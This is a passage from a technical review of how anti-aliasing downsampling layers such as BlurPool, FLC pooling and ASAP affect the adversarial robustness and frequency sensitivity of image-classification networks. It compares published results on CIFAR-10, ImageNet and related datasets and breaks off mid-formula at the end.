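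The experiments therefore show that low-pass filters and altered nonlinearities together protect against small perturbations, but they do not measure the effect of changing the downsampling alone. When Grabinski and colleagues changed only the downsampling, they saw a marginal gain in networks trained on clean images, and BlurPool failed in their single-step adversarial training.

### Shift invariance can make attacks easier

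There is also a theoretical reason why anti-aliasing might reduce robustness. It makes networks more stable under shifts, and Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, prove that such stability can have a cost. They start with a linear classifier, which assigns a row $x$ of $d$ numbers to a class according to whether $w\cdot x$ exceeds a threshold, where $w$ has length 1. Suppose that every shifted copy $x^{(s)}$, wrapped around at the ends, must get the same label. Then $w\cdot x^{(s)}$ is on the same side of the threshold for every shift, and so is its average over all shifts, which is

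$$\frac1d\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}w\cdot x^{(s)}=f(w)\,f(x),\qquad f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_{n}x_n.$$

This average preserves only the mean brightness of $x$. The classifier can therefore separate two classes only if their ranges of mean brightness don't overlap, and the best $w$ has the same weight at every position.

For example, suppose one class is a white dot on a grey background and the other is a black dot in the same place. An ordinary linear classifier can put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image, so an attacker has to erase the dot. A shift-invariant linear classifier can't put its boundary farther than $1/\sqrt d$ from both images, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 224×224 image that distance is 1/224, and the attacker only has to make the whole image very slightly darker or brighter. Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide convolutional networks with two layers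 and a final average have the same weakness, and a real trained network behaved similarly.

Anti-aliasing would not help in this example, because the harmful perturbation is uniform grey, which every low-pass filter passes. Aliasing could make the classifier more robust. An ImageNet ResNet without nonlinearities or prefilters could respond to only 49 pixels, spaced 32 apart. If the dot were on one of those pixels, the distance to the boundary could grow from 1/224 to 1/7. The network would gain this robustness by losing shift invariance.

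Singla and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. On MNIST, they used one convolutional layer with 28×28 kernels and varied the padding around the image. Without padding, the layer is fully connected, and random shifts left its predictions unchanged only 18% of the time. With the most padding, predictions were unchanged 98% of the time, but accuracy under PGD was lower. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least stable under shifts and the most robust of the convolutional networks they compared. But AlexNet differs from newer networks in many other ways, so the MNIST experiment is better evidence. In Grabinski's comparison on MNIST, however, her convolutional network was more robust than a fully connected one at small perturbation budgets.

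Singla and colleagues did not attack a network with BlurPool, and the size of its effect on robustness is hard to predict. Zhang's blur raised the consistency of a ResNet-50 by only 2 points, whereas the padding in the MNIST experiment raised it by 80. The loss of robustness also depends on how the classes differ. When Singla and colleagues built two classes from random perpendicular vectors, 50 in each, the average adversarial perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. When one class consisted of waves with odd frequencies and the other of waves with even frequencies, the convolutional network had the larger average, 0.272 compared with 0.129. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so shift invariance removes no information that distinguishes those two classes.

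## Downsampling in the Fourier domain

A blur with only a few weights always leaves some aliasing. Grabinski and colleagues avoid this by computing the smaller map from the Fourier transform of the larger one, where they delete every frequency above the new Nyquist limit and leave the others unchanged. Their layer, FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, has no trainable weights and no settings to choose.

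### Cropping the spectrum

FLC pooling halves the height and width of an $M\times N$ feature map $f$ in four steps, separately for each channel.

1. Take the Fourier transform of $f$ and divide it by $MN$ to get the coefficients $F[k,l]$.
2. Shift the coefficients so that frequency (0, 0) moves from the corner of the array to its centre. The fastest waves then lie at the edges.
3. Crop the array to its middle half along each axis, which keeps a quarter of the coefficients.
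4. Undo the shift and transform back on the smaller grid, $f'[m,n]=\sum F[k,l]\,e^{2\pi i(2km/M+2ln/N)}$, where the sum runs over the waves that survived the crop.

The crop keeps only one wave from each alias group of four, the one that belongs at that output frequency, so no other wave folds onto it. In the eight-sample example, the filter [1, 2, 1]/4 left 15% of the three-cycle wave and took 15% off the true one-cycle wave. FLC removes the three-cycle wave completely and keeps the one-cycle wave at full strength.

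Grabinski and colleagues point out that even an ideal Gaussian blur does not completely remove any frequency. Other kernels can, but a short one can remove only a few. The response of a kernel with $n$ weights is a polynomial of degree $n-1$ in $e^{-2\pi ik/N}$, so it is zero at no more than $n-1$ frequencies. FLC removes 16 frequencies from a row of 32 values. A kernel would need at least 17 weights to do the same, and Zhang's longest blur has five.

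"Aliasing-free" describes only the downsampling step, because nonlinearities still alias, as Michaeli and colleagues stress.

### Ringing and the Hamming window

The sharp cutoff causes ringing, in which the output overshoots and ripples near edges in the map. This happens because FLC is equivalent in the spatial domain to a filter shaped like the sinc function, $\sin(x)/x$, which oscillates around zero and decays slowly.

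The table shows the effect on a row of eight ones followed by eight zeros. It lists the eight values that remain after different kinds of downsampling, assuming the row wraps around at its ends.

| Downsampling | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain stride | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| [1, 2, 1]/4 blur, then stride | 0.75, 1, 1, 1, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |
| FLC | 0.75, 1.08, 0.94, 1.08, 0.25, −0.08, 0.06, −0.08 |
| ASAP | 0.71, 1.05, 0.97, 1.00, 0.29, −0.05, 0.03, 0.00 |

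The last row shows a later method from the same group, which *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* introduced in 2023 to reduce the ringing. ASAP multiplies the shifted spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth bump that is highest at the centre, and then crops it as FLC does. Along one axis of length $N$, the window multiplies a wave of $k$ cycles by

$$H(k)=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\cos\frac{2\pi k}{N},\qquad \alpha=\tfrac{25}{46}\approx0.54.$$

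This is the frequency response of a kernel with three weights, [0.23, 0.54, 0.23], which is nearly Zhang's [1, 2, 1]/4. ASAP is therefore a short blur followed by FLC. $H$ is still 0.54 at the cutoff, so the crop still creates an abrupt jump, about half as large as before. In the example, the largest overshoot falls from 8% to 5%. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* shows that after four halvings, FLC left ripples around a heart shape, while ASAP left no visible ripples.

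Ringing matters for attacks because it comes from negative filter weights, which can let an attacker change an output by more than the ℓ∞ budget. With a blur whose weights are positive and sum to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change an output by at most ε. On a row of 16 values, the limit is about 1.4ε for FLC and 1.3ε for ASAP. FLC does better against an ℓ2 budget, where its gain never exceeds 1/2, while plain subsampling of an image has a gain of up to 1 on the worst mixture of waves.

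*Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs* (Tomen, 2021) had already used a Hamming window elsewhere, on the kernels of convolutional layers. Together with larger kernels, the window improved accuracy on several datasets and robustness to various attacks.

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* also reports that ASAP preserves an image's power spectrum better than FLC, with an average difference from the original of 185 for ASAP and 240 for FLC. But the standard deviations over 1,000 images are above 27,000, so the averages do not show which method is better.

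### Clean training: small and inconsistent gains

Grabinski and colleagues first trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, with and without FLC.

| Test | Ordinary downsampling | FLC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.08% | 94.66% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 34.08% | 34.65% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 7.15% | 10.00% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 6.68% | 11.27% |
| Common corruptions | 74.38% | 74.70% |

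The PGD results are more informative than the FGSM result because FGSM missed many successful perturbations. Both networks did far better under FGSM at 8/255 than under PGD at an eighth of that budget. Under PGD, FLC raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but the network still misclassified about nine images in ten. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing is not enough by itself, and they attribute the remaining vulnerability to the very high-dimensional spaces in which these networks separate classes.

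The ASAP paper makes a stronger claim about native robustness. Its September 2025 revision, which expands the name as "Aliasing and Sinc Artifact-free Pooling", states that networks with FLC or ASAP are more robust to corruptions and attacks than ordinary networks, with similar clean accuracy. The July 2023 version reports CIFAR-10 results for four architectures, each trained from five random initializations. The next table shows their accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes. The perturbation budget must have been very small, since even the ordinary networks kept about 70% accuracy.

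| Network | Ordinary | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49% ± 0.67 | 74.17% ± 0.60 | 75.06% ± 0.76 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69.36% ± 1.20 | 66.30% ± 0.87 | 71.24% ± 1.86 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 68.75% ± 0.54 | 65.95% ± 1.97 | 67.98% ± 0.90 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55% ± 0.59 | 77.65% ± 0.53 | 78.24% ± 0.44 |

FLC lowered robustness in two of the four architectures. One was the PreAct ResNet-18, where Grabinski and colleagues had earlier found a small gain, so the direction of the effect depends on the training recipe or the test. ASAP was more robust than FLC in all four architectures but less robust than ordinary downsampling in the PreAct ResNet-18. Under FGSM, ASAP lowered accuracy from 79.74% to 77.88% in that network and from 77.92% to 77.22% in the Wide-ResNet-50-2. ASAP's advantage over FLC may come from reduced ringing, but its extra blur also weakens fine detail, and no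 experiment separates the two effects.

The gains on corrupted images were more consistent. ASAP raised accuracy on them in every architecture, by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

FLC also made a PreAct ResNet-18 more stable under shifts. The network gave shifted images the same label 94.46% of the time, compared with 86.48% for ordinary downsampling, 86.19% for BlurPool and 91.47% for the adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues. According to Singla and colleagues, greater shift stability can reduce adversarial robustness. That might explain some of the losses in the table, though nobody has tested it.

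On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 1/255, the robustness gain from ASAP depended almost entirely on the attack. For a ResNet-50, ASAP raised accuracy from 36.00% to 57.72% under FGSM, a single-step attack, but only from 0.07% to 0.67% under APGD, a multi-step attack. Accuracy under APGD stayed below 1.4% for all five architectures tested. The large gains under FGSM therefore show that a single step misses many of the harmful perturbations that several steps still find easily.

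Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs rose more, from 40.80% to 50.76% for the ResNet-50. However, each result comes from a single network. Differences in training could also account for part of that gain, because the ordinary networks came ready-made from the software library PyTorch, while the researchers trained the others themselves. Accuracy on clean photographs rose by about a point in the ResNet-50 and fell by 4.5 points in MobileNet-v2.

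### FGSM training: a large difference

The results look very different when Grabinski and colleagues train against FGSM at 8/255. They compare FLC with BlurPool, the adaptive blur, and wavelet pooling, which splits a feature map into one coarse part and several fine-detail parts and keeps only the coarse one. Wavelet filters are usually short, so some aliasing remains. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at 8/255.

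| Downsampling | Clean, PreAct ResNet-18 | FGSM, PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 3.76% | 28.54% |
| BlurPool | 86.24% | 78.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive blur | 90.35% | 77.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 5.92% | 0.00% |
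| FLC | 84.81% | 58.25% | 36.69% | 38.37% |

The PreAct ResNet-18 with ordinary downsampling shows catastrophic overfitting most clearly. It classified FGSM-attacked images almost as well as clean ones, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. FLC was the only downsampling method that prevented catastrophic overfitting in both architectures. It also remained robust to Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but no gradients. At a budget of 1/255, a PreAct ResNet-18 with FLC had 81.40% accuracy under this attack, compared with 78.04% for ordinary downsampling.

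The collapsed networks still had some resistance to much smaller perturbations. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the PreAct ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 53.10% with ordinary downsampling, 66.88% with BlurPool, and 80.63% with FLC. In the WRN-28-10, however, BlurPool did worse than ordinary downsampling at the same perturbation size (38.45% versus 59.39%), so partially reducing aliasing did not consistently help.

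Grabinski and colleagues found a similar pattern on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD was 36.28% with FLC, 27.55% with ordinary downsampling and early stopping, and below 2% with every other method. FLC's accuracy under AutoAttack was higher, at 49.61%. Since AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test, they suspect that it works less well on this dataset, and the PGD figures are safer to use.

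No network collapsed during training on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack accuracy was 11.13% with ordinary downsampling, 12.43% with BlurPool, 13.76% with wavelet pooling and 15.40% with FLC. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, FLC reached 26.30%, slightly below BlurPool and wavelet pooling. So when training does not collapse, exact anti-aliasing adds a few points of accuracy under one kind of attack and almost none under another.

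The ImageNet comparison is similar. A ResNet-50 with FLC and FGSM training reached 63.52% accuracy on clean images and 27.29% under attack at 4/255. Wong and colleagues' earlier ResNet-50, trained with FGSM and ordinary downsampling, reached 55.62% and 26.24%. The improvement was mostly in clean accuracy.

### How often does the collapse happen?

Whether an ordinary network collapses depends partly on chance. The July 2023 version of *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* trained each network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 from three random starting points. This table shows accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

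| Network | Ordinary | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14% ± 14.88 | 32.23% ± 0.68 | 32.65% ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36% ± 16.35 | 29.69% ± 11.81 | 37.62% ± 0.24 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 32.52% ± 0.35 | 33.15% ± 0.19 | 33.20% ± 0.14 |

The ordinary PreAct ResNet-18, which had 0.16% accuracy under PGD in the earlier paper, didn't collapse in any of these runs. The two papers list the same number of epochs, batch size and peak learning rate for it, so the cause is unclear. Without a collapse, FLC's advantage shrank to 0.6 points.

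The spread for the ordinary ResNet-18 is about what would result if two runs reached 32% and the third fell to zero. FLC's large spread in the Wide-ResNet-50-2 suggests that one of its runs also lost much of its robustness, even though FLC downsamples without aliasing. ASAP was stable in all three architectures, but three runs per architecture are too few to show that it always is.

### What preventing the collapse shows about vulnerability

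Most of FLC's rise from 0.00% to 36.69% comes from comparing it with an ordinary network whose adversarial training had failed, so the rise does not measure the share of vulnerability that aliasing causes. A better comparison is with an ordinary network whose adversarial training also worked.

Grabinski and colleagues compare FLC with ordinary downsampling trained against a stronger attack. An ordinary PreAct ResNet-18 trained against PGD reached 40.35% under attack, and a more elaborate training method called adversarial weight perturbation reached 49.43%. Their table labels these figures as AutoAttack results, but its entry for FLC, 38.41%, is the PGD result, so which attack the other networks faced is unclear. Either way, a network with ordinary downsampling was at least as robust as the one with FLC when trained against a stronger attack. The practical advantage of FLC is speed. An epoch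 with FLC took 34.5 seconds, compared with 27.3 for FGSM training with early stopping and 115.4 for PGD training. On ImageNet, FLC added no measurable time.

Researchers have also prevented the collapse without changing the downsampling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose work Grabinski and colleagues review, added a training penalty that makes the loss less curved around each image, so that a single gradient step finds better perturbations. They also showed that the collapse can happen in a single-layer convolutional network. Other work that Grabinski and colleagues cite links the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step and avoids it by choosing a step length for each image.

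Aliasing may still be one way the collapse happens. In the networks Grabinski measured, aliasing jumped at the same time as the collapse, and FLC makes such a jump impossible at the downsampling steps. This would explain why FLC stabilizes FGSM training, but not why networks trained on clean images are vulnerable, since those networks never train against FGSM and FLC barely helps them.

### Absent aliasing or lost detail?

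FLC stops fine waves from turning into false coarse ones and keeps their information from reaching later layers. In a single channel, these are the same operation, because a wave above the new Nyquist limit can only pass through a stride as an alias. A network with FLC might resist the collapse simply because it has less fine detail to overfit.

When Grabinski and colleagues ran AutoAttack on FGSM-trained networks, the perturbations for the ordinary network had strong high-frequency patterns, while those for the FLC network changed the broad structure of the image. This difference fits both explanations, because an attacker would stop using fine patterns whether the network had stopped aliasing them or had just become insensitive to them.

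The loss of detail lowered clean accuracy by only 0.42 points after clean training. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* cites a larger drop of 4% to 5% when the images themselves are low-pass filtered. FLC acts on feature maps, so earlier layers can use the fine detail and convert it into coarser features before it is removed.

In a small experiment in the supplement to the FLC paper, Grabinski and her co-authors tested whether FLC discards too much. They gave the network a second path around each FLC layer and added its output to FLC's. In one version, the second path kept only the high frequencies and downsampled them with a plain stride. In the other, it downsampled the whole feature map in the ordinary way.

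| Downsampling, FGSM training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FLC | 84.81% | 38.41% |
| FLC plus strided high frequencies | 85.38% | 38.02% |
| FLC plus ordinary downsampling | 85.37% | 38.30% |

They conclude that keeping the discarded detail isn't worth the extra computation. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that FLC works by preventing aliasing. The strided high frequencies are the aliases that FLC removes. If the two paths have equal weight, their sum is what plain striding would produce, because the low and high frequencies together make up the whole map. Yet the network didn't collapse, and it lost at most 0.4 points of robustness.

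This result counts equally against the idea that FLC works by withholding fine detail, since the second path made that detail available again. But the second path may have been too weak to matter. The models grew by about 4 kilobytes, which suggests that the path added roughly a thousand weights, and training could have made those weights small. The result could also be due to chance, given how much the ordinary networks varied between runs. To separate the explanations, researchers could apply FLC's cutoff at layers that keep their full size, where it would remove detail but there is no stride to cause aliasing.

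Networks that restore blurred photographs provide some evidence that preserving detail can help. *Beware of Aliases* (2024) attacked several of them with ten steps of PGD and measured how close their output was to the sharp original. A network with FLC scored 16.00 dB, and a design that keeps the high frequencies scored 18.91 dB. That design also changes the upsampling, so the pooling may not explain the whole difference. Unlike a classifier, a restoration network also needs fine detail in its output.

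### Moving high frequencies below the cutoff

Another way to keep the detail without aliasing is to make it coarser before the stride. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, developed such a method for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They begin with a measure they call the aliasing ratio, which is the share of a feature map's power that lies above the new Nyquist limit:

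$$R=\frac{\sum_{(k,l)\in\mathcal H}|F[k,l]|^2}{\sum_{k,l}|F[k,l]|^2},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of waves above that limit. Because $R$ is a ratio, multiplying the whole map by a constant does not change it, which avoids a weakness of Grabinski's measure. But it describes the map before downsampling, so it gives the amount of power at risk of folding and doesn't show how much damage the folding does.

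Images with a higher ratio had lower segmentation accuracy in a ResNet-50 and in two newer architectures. Chen and colleagues call this "aliasing degradation". Images full of fine detail also have more boundaries and small objects, which are hard to label even without aliasing, so the correlation alone does not show that aliasing lowers accuracy.

Their method, Spatial Frequency Modulation, uses a small module to find areas of the feature map with fine detail. It then resamples the map onto a grid of the same size, with sampling points packed more densely in those areas. Doubling the density halves the frequency. For example, stripes with 0.4 cycles per pixel end up with 0.2 cycles per sample, below the limit of 0.25 for a stride of 2. The network then downsamples as usual. Near the output, a second module reverses the distortion by computing each pixel from the three nearest samples.

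On ADE20K, a standard segmentation dataset, the method improved two strong networks by 1.5 and 1.4 points of mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Chen and colleagues also report that it improves robustness to adversarial attacks. If the resampling causes the gain in robustness, that would support the absence of aliasing, rather than the loss of detail, as the explanation, because the method removes much less detail than FLC does. However, the sampling points depend on the image, so an attacker can move them too, and a convincing test needs an attack that accounts for this.

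The number of samples is also fixed, so packing them more densely in one area spreads them out elsewhere. This works well for a photograph with a few detailed objects against a smooth background. A perturbation that covers the whole image with a single fine wave leaves no smooth area where the samples can be spread out.

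## Sensitivity measured one frequency at a time

Accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack combines a network's weaknesses at all frequencies into one number. Adding a single wave to the test images measures the network's sensitivity at that wave's frequency. This is useful for studying aliasing because folding starts at a definite frequency, the Nyquist limit of the downsampled feature map.

### Fourier heat maps

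*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* introduces a tool called the Fourier heat map. For each frequency $(i,j)$, let $U_{i,j}$ be a real wave of that frequency with an ℓ2 norm of 1. Every test image $X$ is replaced by

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the size of the perturbation and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The network's error rate on these images gives one point of the map. Tsuzuku and Sato made similar maps with a few differences. They recorded the fool ratio on a single batch of images per frequency, limited the wave by its ℓ∞ size, and added the same wave to all three colour channels. The original method perturbs each channel independently.

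*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that waves aligned across the colour channels do more damage at high frequencies, while waves with random signs in each channel do more at middle and low frequencies. One network looked fairly robust to waves with random signs, but aligned high-frequency waves with a norm of only 2 raised its CIFAR-10 error to 80%. A sensitivity map that uses one fixed colour pattern can therefore miss the most harmful wave at a given frequency. Striding folds every channel in the same way, so the difference between aligned and random-sign waves must come from the network's weights.

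If folding causes the sensitivity, an anti-aliasing layer should lower it above the new Nyquist limit and leave it largely unchanged at lower frequencies. For a CIFAR-10 network, the limit at the first halving is 8 cycles per image. Some sensitivity may remain above the limit because ReLUs before that layer have already converted part of a fine wave into other frequencies. A drop would not prove that folding caused the sensitivity, since the filter also removes fine detail. But if sensitivity above the limit stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the aliasing explanation.

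The heat map of an ordinary network is a much weaker test, because nearly every wave is above some layer's limit. A Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 halves its maps twice, so only waves with fewer than 4 cycles along both axes, about 5% of the total, stay below every limit. In an ImageNet ResNet, the share is 0.1%. *A Fourier Perspective* found that standard networks on both datasets were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Aliasing or any reliance on fine detail could produce this pattern.

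Training alone can also change which frequencies a network is sensitive to. On CIFAR-10, *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) reports error rates above 80% at high frequencies for a standard network. Data augmentation made the network more robust at those frequencies, but it remained sensitive to intermediate ones. Anti-aliasing is therefore not the only way to reduce sensitivity to high frequencies.

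### Waves compared with noise and single pixels

Tsuzuku and Sato searched for the wave with the highest fool ratio for each network and dataset, then compared it with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size. The table gives the fool ratios of both at size 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and at 30/255 on SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

| Network | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, wave | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, wave | SVHN, noise | SVHN, wave |
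|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.0% | 63.3% | 13.0% | 83.4% | 3.1% | 64.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 8.1% | 82.3% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 5.2% | 90.8% |
| VGG | 6.8% | 72.2% | 25.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet | 5.4% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 72.3% | 4.6% | 50.5% |

For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, one fixed wave changed ten times as many predictions as noise did. A wave has a somewhat larger ℓ2 norm than uniform noise with the same peak, by a factor of at least 1.2, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. The zeros for VGG on SVHN are unlike the other results and may mean that the network failed to train and gave every image the same label. On MNIST, waves had almost no effect on three of the four networks.

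The search gives the wave an advantage over random noise, so Tsuzuku and Sato also searched over single pixels. They raised one pixel at a time to full brightness, and the fool ratio was close to zero in every setting. The comparison is reasonably fair on CIFAR-10, where the wave has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5 and brightening a pixel changes the image by at most 1.7. On ImageNet the wave is more than ten times as large as the pixel change, so the result there means little.

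The pixel test supports the idea that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to waves, but it doesn't test folding, because linear convolutional networks are most sensitive to single waves even without a stride.

They also tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In most cases it lacked sensitive spots like those of the convolutional networks and was more resistant to waves. This suggests that the architecture matters, since both kinds of network learned from the same images. However, a fully connected network lacks both convolution and downsampling, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A convolutional network that keeps its maps at full size would be a better control.

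### The pattern across frequencies

Waves of similar frequency had similar effects on the convolutional networks. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to small kernels, whose response can change only gradually with frequency. To check, they trained single 3×3 convolutional layers to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, and each layer also responded strongly to waves of nearby frequencies.

This explanation doesn't require stride, but it is compatible with folding, because neighbouring waves mostly fold onto neighbouring waves. It counts against the linear model in which a wave changes the label only by folding onto uniform grey. For a Wide ResNet that halves its resolution twice, that model would give a heat map with isolated spots at multiples of 8 cycles.

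On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to the highest ones. *A Fourier Perspective* seems to conflict with this result, but its main ImageNet map covers only waves of up to 31 of a possible 112 cycles. Its map of the full spectrum, made with a larger perturbation, shows error of at least 95% across a large region around the low-frequency centre.

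A simple aliasing account does not easily explain the middle-frequency peak. If the first strided convolution did not filter its input, the finest waves would fold onto the coarsest ones and should do great harm. The account could still hold if the first 7×7 kernels have learned to block the finest waves and the harmful folding happens deeper in the network. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that these kernels are wide enough to learn this, and Ribeiro and Schön found more aliasing in deeper layers. But the peak might also arise just because the learned filters respond best to middle frequencies, whatever the stride.

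In Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison on small images, LeNet and DenseNet were less sensitive than the other networks. They suggest that max pooling mixes the waves and makes them less effective, but they did not test this, and it does not fit the standard designs well. VGG normally uses max pooling throughout, whereas DenseNet's small-image version halves its feature maps with average pooling. If Tsuzuku and Sato used those designs, the least sensitive network on CIFAR-10 had average pooling, a weak prefilter, as the aliasing account would predict. This is weak evidence because the four networks differ in many other ways. Max pooling creates new high frequencies just before its stride, so evidence that it protects a network would count against the aliasing account.

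The ImageNet attack used a single wave for all four architectures. At 10/255, it changed 35% to 50% of predictions, while noise changed 8% to 12%. Universal perturbations that other researchers had optimized on training data changed 46% to 65%. Keeping only the sign of the wave, which turns smooth stripes into hard-edged ones, raised the share of predictions it changed to between 40% and 53%. The hard-edged version has a larger ℓ2 norm and contains additional frequencies, so it no longer tests one frequency alone.

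### Sensitivity from the gradient

Heat maps require a separate test for every frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, instead computed the sensitivity to all frequencies from one gradient. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged it over the colour channels and applied the Fourier transform. With a transform that preserves lengths, the chain rule makes the result, $F$, the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. They then added up its power in rings around the zero frequency:

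$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F[u,v]|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|F[u,v]|^2}.$$

Here $r(u,v)$ is the distance from the zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. $P_k$ is the share of the gradient's power in ring $k$, and it is averaged over 1,000 images.

A ResNet-50 was most sensitive to high frequencies after standard training on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies after standard training on SVHN. Both datasets have 32×32 images, so the same waves fold together in both networks. The training data must have caused the difference, presumably by changing the filters. Single-wave tests gave similar results, with the most errors at medium to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to medium frequencies on SVHN.

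On ImageNet, standard networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle, which agrees with Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps. Sensitivity also varied with architecture. InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was sensitive to middle and high ones. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all the datasets.

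Krishnamachari and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the share of the gradient in unwanted frequency bands. This moved the sensitivity to low, middle or high frequencies without changing the downsampling. They then removed all waves beyond a radius of 7 cycles from the CIFAR-10 test images. The standard ResNet-50 fell from 94.9% to 24.9% accuracy, while one trained to favour low frequencies fell only from 87.1% to 84.4%. With standard training, the network evidently needed fine detail to classify clean images correctly. Its sensitivity to fine waves may therefore come largely from using real information at those frequencies, and less from a side effect of striding.

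Larger rings contain more waves, so even a gradient of pure noise would have its largest share near the edge of the spectrum, at a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10. This makes the high-frequency result on CIFAR-10 less striking than the low-frequency result on SVHN. The measure also misses any sensitivity to waves with opposite signs in different colour channels, because it averages the channels.

If an anti-aliasing filter removed all sensitivity above the cutoff and changed nothing below it, the shares below the cutoff would still rise, because all the shares must add up to 1. A test of the prediction therefore also needs the absolute power in each ring.

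### The frequencies that attacks use

Another approach is to attack a network and take the Fourier transform of the perturbations. Tsuzuku and Sato found that FGSM perturbations were concentrated near the frequencies where single waves worked best. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a similar match between PGD perturbations and their own measure. They point out that this is expected, because PGD follows the same gradient that the measure describes. The match is therefore not independent evidence about what makes a network vulnerable.

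Grabinski examined the perturbations that AutoAttack found for CIFAR-10 networks. The perturbations were mainly at middle frequencies for a standard network and at low frequencies for adversarially trained ones. She also attacked an FGSM-trained PreAct ResNet-18 just before and after catastrophic overfitting. At epochs 179 and 180, the perturbations resembled those for other robust networks, but by epochs 181 and 182 they had shifted to high frequencies.

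The timing of that shift fits the aliasing account, since Grabinski's measure of aliasing jumped at the same point and fine waves are the ones that fold. But more aliasing does not simply mean finer attacks, because she measured more aliasing in a standard PreAct ResNet-18 than in a collapsed one, and attacks on the standard network used coarser waves. It's also hard to say whether the middle-frequency perturbations folded at the first stride, because that stride's Nyquist limit of 8 cycles is in the middle of the spectrum.

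The choice of attack also affects the spectrum. In *A Fourier Perspective*, PGD perturbations for a standard CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, without the middle-frequency concentration that Grabinski saw with AutoAttack. The paper warns that such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. A spectrum describes only the perturbations the attack produced, and the network may be almost as sensitive to others.

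### Anti-aliased networks at each frequency

The direct test would compare heat maps for the same architecture with and without anti-aliasing. A limited literature search found no such comparison for BlurPool, FLC pooling or a similar layer, and no single-wave attack tested on both versions of a network.

The closest experiment found is a band-removal test by Vasconcelos and colleagues. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 with blur filters on unfiltered images, then tested both on photographs with one of 16 frequency bands removed. The network with blur filters performed better whichever band was missing, and dividing the spectrum into 8 or 32 bands gave similar results.

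The blurred network also had a small lead on unfiltered photographs, 77.76% compared with 77.36%, so some lead in every band is unsurprising. Whether removing particular frequencies widened that lead is more informative. If the aliasing account is right, the lead should grow more when fine bands are removed, because this takes away content that only the ordinary network folds. But if aliasing can corrupt every frequency, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, it is hard to say which pattern would count against the account.

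Removing a band is also a different test from adding a wave. Photographs have little power at high frequencies, so they look almost unchanged with those bands removed. The heat-map test adds a wave of the same size at each frequency, which makes it a much harsher test at high frequencies. The blurred network also has an ordinary first convolution, where input waves above 56 cycles can still fold if the learned kernels let them through.

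Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attacked networks with and without anti-aliasing but reported only overall accuracy. In their TinyImageNet examples, the perturbations for the anti-aliased network follow the edges in the photograph somewhat more closely, but without spectra it is unclear which frequencies changed.

Ordinary PGD accuracy cannot fill this gap, because very different changes in sensitivity can have the same effect on it. For a small perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest possible increase in the loss is approximately

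$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{u,v}|F[u,v]|^2},$$

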